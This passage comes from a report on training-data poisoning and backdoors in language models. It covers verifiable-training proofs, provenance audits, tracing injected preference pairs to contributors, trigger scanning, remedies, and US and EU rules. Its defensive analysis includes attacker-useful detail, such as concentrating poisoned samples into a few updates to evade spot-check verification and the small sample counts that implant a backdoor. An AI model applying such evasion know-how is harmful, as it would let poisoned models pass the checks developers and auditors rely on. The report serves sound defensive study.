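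Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept a small chance of missing a false update in return for much less computation. For each update, their system logs a hash of the data and fingerprints of the model's state before and after. Once an entry is fixed, the system recomputes that update with a probability of about 1%, so the trainer can't tell in advance which updates will be checked. The system also records a hash of the training code and limits its size so that the trainer can't hide samples in it.

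The models tested had 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. It detected nearly every secret addition, removal or swap of training data that was large enough, according to earlier studies, to poison a model. A statistical method from 2023 did much worse at detecting added data, because it checks for signs that the model was recently trained on each declared sample, and those signs remain when the trainer also uses undeclared samples.

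These detection rates depend on how the attack is spread over the run. Liu and Sharma distributed their changes evenly. If the system recomputes a share $p$ of the updates, a trainer who falsifies $k$ of them escapes with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the system would catch a trainer who falsified 300 updates 95% of the time. A hundred undeclared samples shuffled into a dataset of 100,000 would land in about 98 batches of 32 and have a 63% chance of being caught. If the trainer packed them into four updates, that chance would fall to 4%. Four updates could be enough, since Pythia learned a backdoor after about four fully poisoned updates. To catch four false updates 95% of the time, the system would have to recompute 53% of the run. This may be practical for fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining.

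The system also relies on a program that holds the signing keys and runs on the trainer's own computer, with its code scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code or change it unnoticed. A trainer who extracted the keys could write a false log with valid signatures. A purely cryptographic replacement exists, but the reported speeds are for the scrambled program.

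### Why a valid proof can certify a poisoned model

A proof of training establishes two facts about a dataset $D$ with published root $R$:

$$\text{Root}(D) = R \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_T = \text{Train}(\theta_0, D),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta_T$ the final one. Neither says anything about what the samples teach.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* outlines a version of its proofs for DPO. Suppose a developer uses it with the made-up delivery of 100,000 preference pairs, 100 of them injected, and publishes the root of the delivery before training on the pairs. The membership check passes because every injected pair belongs to the tree. The check on the updates also passes because the program calculates them correctly from those pairs. The final proof is valid, but the model has the backdoor. If the developer had secretly left out the 100 injected pairs, the proof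 would fail even though the model would be safer.

The proofs can enforce some limits on contributors. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes how they can show, for example, that medical samples made up no more than 5% of a pass through the data. A developer could presumably use the same method to prove that no account supplied more than 50 samples, if the dataset recorded which account supplied each one. The two hostile accounts in the example would comply with that limit because they supplied exactly 50 samples each.

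After somebody discovers a backdoor, a proof still prevents the developer from presenting a cleaner dataset as the one it used, and it limits the search for the backdoor's source to the published dataset and the starting model. With Liu and Sharma's system, anyone can also ask whether a particular passage was in the training data. The system compares hashes, so it would find an exact copy of an injected sample but not a paraphrase.

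### Auditing a model without the developer's help

All of these proofs require the developer's cooperation. Without it, an outsider can only study the text the model writes. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such text is enough to show that a developer fine-tuned a model on someone else's dataset.

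Huang and colleagues first show why testing single records is unreliable. They fine-tuned a model on real conversations between patients and doctors, then applied a common test in which a lower score suggests that the model has seen the text. The real conversations scored higher than synthetic ones from ChatGPT that the model had never trained on, so the test identified the wrong dataset. They think the synthetic text scored lower because it is simpler and so easier to predict.

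Their own method compares whole collections of text. The auditor starts with blank or generic prompts, turns the model's answers into new prompts, and collects about 2,000 outputs. It then compares these with about 2,000 samples from the suspected source:

$$\Delta = \frac{m}{e^{k\gamma}}.$$

Here $m$ measures how similar the two collections are in meaning, from 0 to 1, $\gamma$ measures how differently they use words, and $k$ sets how much wording counts. Two medical datasets from different sources may be close in meaning, so wording helps tell them apart. For Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the real conversations, $m$ was 0.762 and $e^{k\gamma}$ was 1.147, giving a score of 0.66. The synthetic conversations scored 0.43. The audit reports a match only if the score is above 0.5 by a statistically reliable margin.

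The tests covered three open models with 2.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, most of them fine-tuned on 7,000 medical or legal samples. The method still worked when the developer paraphrased the data first, or trained the final model on the answers of another model trained on the data. It also identified the source of 3,000 samples used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano through OpenAI's service. Averaged over a range of thresholds, it detected 95.62% of real uses and wrongly flagged 4.38% of unrelated datasets as used. Huang and colleagues looked at these same datasets when setting their thresholds, so the error rates could be higher on new ones. Even at 4.38%, an owner who audited 20 unrelated models would have a 59% chance of wrongly accusing at least one developer.

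This kind of audit can't find a few injected samples. If 100 of a model's 100,000 training samples were injected and its outputs reflected the data in proportion, about 2 of the 2,000 outputs would resemble them, which would hardly affect the score. A backdoor wouldn't show up in the outputs unless a prompt happened to contain the trigger. The audit is more useful when somebody has already found a poisoned dataset and wants to know which models depend on it. It also carries a privacy risk, because the same outputs can reveal personal information from the training data.

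| Method | Was the declared data used? | Was other data used? | Tested on | Cost or error rate | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKPROV* | Not established, despite the claim | Not established | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 or 122 seconds per proof | The authority that signs the dataset |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Yes | Yes, from the starting model onwards | LoRA on an unnamed base model | 17 to 31 seconds per update | The starting model |
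| Liu and Sharma | Yes, with high probability | Yes, if enough updates are false | 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time for the largest model | The scrambled program |
| Huang and colleagues | Usually, if it shaped the model's writing | No | 2.8 billion to 8 billion parameters; GPT-4.1 nano | 4.4% missed, 4.4% false alarms | The reference samples |

### From a bad output to a contributor

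Suppose a user reports that a coding model leaves out a security check whenever a request mentions a certain software library. An investigator would first vary the request gradually to find which part triggers the omission. They would then run the request on the copies of the model that the developer saved after each training stage. If the behaviour first appears after DPO, they would examine the preference data. All the saved copies are worth testing, because clean preference training can hide a backdoor that later data revives.

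A record of the batch order can narrow the search further. If the developer saved a copy of the model every 125 updates in a run of 3,125, there are 25 copies. An investigator can test the middle copy and then keep halving the range, which takes about five tests to find the interval where the behaviour appeared. With 64 samples in each batch, that interval contains 8,000 of the run's 200,000 samples. The method works best if the injected samples arrived together. If the developer shuffled them through the whole run, the behaviour builds up gradually and no single interval accounts for it.

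The investigator can then rank the remaining samples by their estimated influence on the bad output. This works better for some behaviours than others. Such a ranking identified the backdoor samples in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* almost perfectly, but removing highly ranked pairs hardly changed Olmo 3's sycophancy.

Even an imperfect ranking can identify a contributor. Suppose the 200 highest-ranked pairs in the made-up delivery include 60 of the 100 injected ones. The two hostile accounts would have about 30 pairs each on the list, while the 1,998 honest accounts would average 0.07. If 100 hostile accounts had instead injected one pair each, about 60 of them would appear once, and the ranking would not distinguish them from the roughly 130 honest accounts that also appeared once. The investigator would have to look for something the 60 injected pairs share, such as the login that last edited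 them.

A high rank shows only that a sample probably contributed to the behaviour. A stronger test is to retrain without the suspected source and see whether the behaviour disappears. With 20 possible sources, the investigator can leave out half, see whether the behaviour persists, and keep halving the remaining candidates. This takes about five training runs instead of 20, or $600 instead of $2,400 at the average price of the fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues audited. Halving works only if one source is responsible. Even then, the identified source may belong to someone who did nothing wrong, if they rented out their account or an intruder changed the labels afterwards.

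### Looking for a trigger that nobody has reported

A developer who has no bad output to start from can scan the finished model for inputs that make it misbehave. There are too many inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers, and testing them at 1,000 a second would take over 30,000 years. A scanner needs a shortcut, such as repeatedly adjusting the input to make a harmful answer more probable. This method requires the developer to guess what the harmful answer would be.

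Scanning for a backdoor also requires guessing what form the trigger takes. A search for short, strange phrases would not find a backdoor that depends on the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor*, or on the year, as in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues. A scanner's false-negative rate therefore applies only to the kinds of backdoor it was tested on.

The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built could read the training data and query the model, but it still missed 43.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a developer thought there was a 10% chance that a model had been attacked, a clean result with those error rates would lower that estimate to 4.7%. A scanner with access only to the model has less evidence and may well miss more attacks.

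### Removing the behaviour

The most dependable remedy is to retrain from a model saved before the poisoned stage, leaving out the injected samples. This removes the cause only if the investigator found all or nearly all of them. If a search finds 90 of 100, the remaining 10 are fewer than most backdoors need, though 10 repeated samples were enough to compromise GPT-4.1. Discarding everything from the suspect source is safer but also loses some legitimate data.

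Restoring a saved copy is much faster, if one exists from before the model was trained on any injected samples. Shuffling makes this unlikely within a stage. If 100 injected samples are scattered at random over 3,125 updates, the first appears at about update 31 on average. The last clean copy would then come from about the first 1% of the run, so the developer might as well repeat the whole stage. If the samples were in a delivery used only in the last tenth of training, the developer could keep the first nine tenths.

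Later stages have to be repeated as well. A developer who finds injected samples in the preference data must go back to the SFT model, then run DPO and reinforcement learning again. Any model fine-tuned from the poisoned one must also be retrained from a clean model, and any model trained on the poisoned model's answers may need to be.

A developer can do further clean training without a list of the injected samples. This training can also be quick if the developer knows the unwanted behaviour. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 100 samples aimed at the behaviour greatly weakened a backdoor. But nobody can easily tell whether a backdoor is gone or only inactive. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean DPO suppressed a backdoor without removing it.

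Unlearning tries to produce the model that would have resulted without certain samples, but without retraining it. One approach is to reverse their estimated influence. For a set $S$ of injected samples in a dataset of $n$, the corrected weights are approximately

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\sum_{z \in S}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ and $H$ are the gradient and curvature used in influence estimates. The approximation is good when removing the samples would change the model only slightly. A backdoor that takes the model from refusing nearly every request to accepting nearly every one is not a slight change, and $H$ itself is only an estimate in a large model. Unlearning also leaves the effects of any sample missing from $S$.

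*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls unlearning that outsiders can verify "still embryonic". It outlines a method in which the developer goes back through the recorded updates, repeats the affected ones without the unwanted samples, and issues a new proof. If the samples were shuffled, this would again mean repeating almost the entire run.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What can go wrong |
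|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the source | A clean starting model and the source of the injected samples | Another hostile source remains |
| Restoring an earlier copy | A copy saved before the first injected sample | The copy is too old to be useful |
| Further clean training | Clean data, ideally aimed at the behaviour | The backdoor is only inactive |
| Unlearning | A complete list of injected samples | The correction is inaccurate or incomplete |

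A developer who knows the trigger can measure whether a remedy worked. If none of 300 varied test prompts containing the trigger produces the behaviour, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This test does not cover other triggers. If the attacker used two and the developer knows of only one, further clean training aimed at the known trigger might leave the other intact.

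### Withdrawing a steering vector

Steering is far easier to undo because the vector is separate from the model's weights. A developer can restore the original model immediately by no longer adding the vector.

Removing particular pairs from the vector is also exact. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations for pair $i$, and $S$ is the set of injected pairs, the vector without them is

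$$v' = \frac{N v - \sum_{i \in S} d_i}{N - |S|}.$$

Undoing an injection in a dataset of 800 pairs takes a few subtractions if the developer saved the activations. Otherwise, the model has to process at most 1,600 short texts again, but no training is needed.

The investigator can also calculate how much each pair contributed to a harmful effect. If $\hat r$ is a direction associated with refusal, pair $i$ adds exactly $(d_i \cdot \hat r)/N$ to the vector's component in that direction. A few pairs with unusually large contributions would stand out. But the attack by Aidakhmetov and colleagues spread small edits through a whole dataset of 20 pairs. A total component of 0.48 in a vector of length 1 averages only 0.024 per pair, so there may be no obvious pairs to remove. The developer would do better to discard the dataset and write 20 new pairs.

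Withdrawing the vector doesn't affect copies other people have downloaded, or text the model wrote while the vector was active. If a developer has used that text as SFT data, the harmful tendency may be in another model's weights, and removing it could require retraining.

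## What do security guidance and law require of data suppliers and developers?

Government agencies recommend many of the records and checks described so far, but following their advice is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to manage the origin of their training data and take measures against data poisoning, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models must already publish a summary of their training content, but this rule is meant for transparency and does little to expose an injected sample.

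### The security agencies' advice

The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their guidance in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, though some of the advice is for people who compile datasets or train models.

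The agencies recommend tracking the origin of data in a signed, append-only database. They want signatures on the data used for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who later revises a dataset should sign the revision. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

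These rules would make it harder for an intruder to swap labels after approval, because an authorised person would have to sign each swap. They would not stop the two hostile accounts in the hypothetical delivery of 100,000 preference pairs, because the vendor would sign their 100 injected pairs along with the rest.

The agencies advise buyers of third-party data to check it for malicious or inaccurate material before storing it, and to sign it when it arrives. Buyers should also "strongly consider" asking the supplier to certify formally that the data contain nothing known to be compromised. In the example, the vendor could honestly provide this certificate, because nobody has noticed the injected pairs. The certificate is more useful against a vendor that knows about a problem and would rather not disclose it.

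User feedback should get the same protection as other training data, and the agencies want developers to retest the model each time they add some. This is sensible given how far a few hundred upvotes shifted a model in experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

The advice on signatures does not clearly cover steering, because it applies to processes that "affect model parameters" and a steering vector does not change the model's weights. A developer could follow this advice fully, signing every preference pair, and still use an unsigned steering dataset of 40 texts. The agencies' broader advice to use trusted sources also covers data for operating AI systems, so it presumably includes steering data.

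### Where later experiments disagree

The agencies' advice to outnumber a few poisoned samples with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks weak. In later experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data hardly changed how many injected samples a backdoor needed, and Clarke and colleagues found a case in which it strengthened the backdoor.

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean data did help when it came after all the injected samples. A developer might therefore benefit from training on its most trusted data last, although this wouldn't help if that data were poisoned too.

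The agencies also suggest a way to distinguish an attack from data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a model receives after release. They consider an attack more likely if the model's inputs or performance change suddenly. This may work for an attack that damages overall performance, but a backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

The agencies call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods. Ideally, dataset compilers and model developers would describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. The guidance does not set a minimum detection rate or specify which attacks to test.

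### NIST on the limits of defences

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Methods that remove suspicious samples work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy.

Researchers designed most defences against backdoors mainly for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, such as the same small patch in every poisoned picture. Some of these defences work by reconstructing the patch, but there is nothing comparable to reconstruct when the trigger is a year or a writing style.

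NIST also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless one makes assumptions about the attack. For example, if every coding sample that uses a certain library omits a security check, an attacker may have written those samples, or the library's users may have a bad habit. A defender can't tell which from the text alone without assuming something about how an attack would differ from the habit. A record of who wrote the samples could at least show whether they all came from one account.

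Researchers also test defences under different conditions, so their results are often not comparable. NIST wants standard benchmarks and wants researchers to try to break the defences they propose. It notes that new defences often look powerful until someone tests them against an attack their designers did not expect.

Real poisoning has happened in other kinds of systems. NIST's examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Both systems kept learning from what the public sent them, so the attackers didn't need to compromise a data supplier. These cases support the agencies' advice to treat user feedback as training data, but they provide little evidence about how often contractors or vendors inject samples.

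NIST recommends access controls, provenance records and hash checks on downloads, but does not expect them to stop every attack. It also suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm from bad outputs. For a coding model, this could mean running security tests on the code it writes before anyone deploys that code. These tests might catch a missing security check even if nobody found the training samples that led the model to omit it.

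NIST published the taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), in March 2025. It has since corrected the file and noted another error to fix in a future revision, but its publication page lists no newer edition. Like the agencies' guidance, the taxonomy is not binding, and NIST describes it as "voluntary guidance".

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

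The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has special rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10, on data quality and management, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, bear directly on injected samples. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out, only high-risk systems have to meet the requirements in Article 15. Training a general chatbot does not by itself make a company subject to them.

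The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. Those practices must address how the data were collected, where they came from, and preparation steps such as annotation, labelling and cleaning. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for their intended purpose. The Commission's plain-language summary, which is not legally binding, omits "to the best extent possible".

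This standard fits preference data poorly, where honest annotators often disagree about which label is wrong. In the made-up delivery, the 100 injected pairs would raise the share of wrong labels by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a provider could measure label quality carefully and still miss them.

Article 10 applies its requirements to datasets, and a provider may meet the quality standard through a combination of datasets. The article does not require a record of who wrote each sample. A provider could describe the vendor, the instructions and the review process without being able to trace any pair to an account. It may keep more detailed records, and would need them to investigate an attack.

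Article 15 mentions data poisoning by name. The version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which predates the 2026 amendments, requires providers to use measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so providers decide which to use, for example provenance records, filters or limits on each contributor.

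Article 15 is less clear about hostile contractors. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but a contractor is authorised to submit labels, though not to use them to sabotage the model. The sentence on data poisoning is not limited to outsiders, so it is probably best read as requiring providers to consider contributors they have approved.

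Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to a model that trains on conversations containing its own earlier answers, even if no user is trying to manipulate it.

### When the high-risk rules apply

Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later.

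The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For high-risk systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, a one-year delay according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for its changes. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for assessing whether systems meet the requirements. The new law also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety rules already provide equivalent protection, so a medical device and a credit-scoring system might have somewhat different duties.

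### The public summary for general-purpose models

Separate duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. *Article 53* requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the template limits the administrative burden to what the summary's purpose requires.

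Like a datasheet, a summary of a whole training corpus can't identify one injected sample. If someone later discovers that a public dataset is poisoned, a summary that names the dataset might still help users find out which models to test.

Developers must also keep technical documentation detailing how they built the model. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which supervises these models, can request this documentation. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain information for them. The documentation could contain much more about the data than the public summary does, but it may not record each sample.

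Companies that build on someone else's model may have little information about its training data. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open-source model to assess loan applicants. The bank's system is high-risk, so the bank must consider whether the original model was poisoned. But developers of open-source models can be exempt from keeping the technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on their models. They still have to publish the summary of their training data, which may be the only description the bank gets. Unless the developer has chosen to publish more, the bank can't check the samples and has to rely on tests of the finished model.

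### Who would check the data?

Most of these rules and recommendations rely on developers and suppliers to check themselves. The US agencies suggest that users of a model review its developer's security claims before accepting the model, but those users would still be reviewing only what the developer says. The AI Office can ask for documents, but an accurate description of a vendor's review process would not show that the reviewers missed 100 pairs.

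A developer can commit to stricter checks in its security policy or in contracts, but those commitments only make a difference here if they cover the supplier's systems. A rule that only two of the developer's employees may edit a dataset does little if any of the vendor's staff can edit it before delivery. An outside auditor would also need the samples, the labels as first submitted and the log of later changes. With only the policy and the final hash, the auditor could confirm that the procedure was followed, but not that it worked.

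A customer could test the procedure by having someone plant harmless, secretly marked bad pairs among the samples a vendor's reviewers check. If the reviewers caught none of 20, the customer could be about 95% confident that they catch fewer than 14% of similar samples. The customer would have to remove the planted pairs before training, and the result wouldn't apply to subtler attacks. But the test would measure how well the procedure works, and neither the guidance nor the articles of the AI Act discussed here specify such a measurement.

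| Source | Binding or voluntary | Who it covers | Records | Test of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Voluntary | Organisations that use AI, dataset compilers and model developers | Signed datasets, with a new entry for each lasting change to an item | No required test; suppliers should ideally show test results for their filters |
| NIST | Voluntary | Anyone managing attacks on machine learning | Provenance records and hashes, with no required level of detail | No required test; calls for benchmarks and attempts to break new defences |
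| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems | Per dataset | Data must be as free of errors as possible; no poisoning test |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | Providers of high-risk systems | None specified | Measures "where appropriate"; no required detection rate |
| AI Act, Article 53: public summary | Binding since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | Summary of all training content | None |
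| AI Act, Article 53: technical documentation | Binding since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Details of the development process | None for poisoning; the AI Office can request the documentation |
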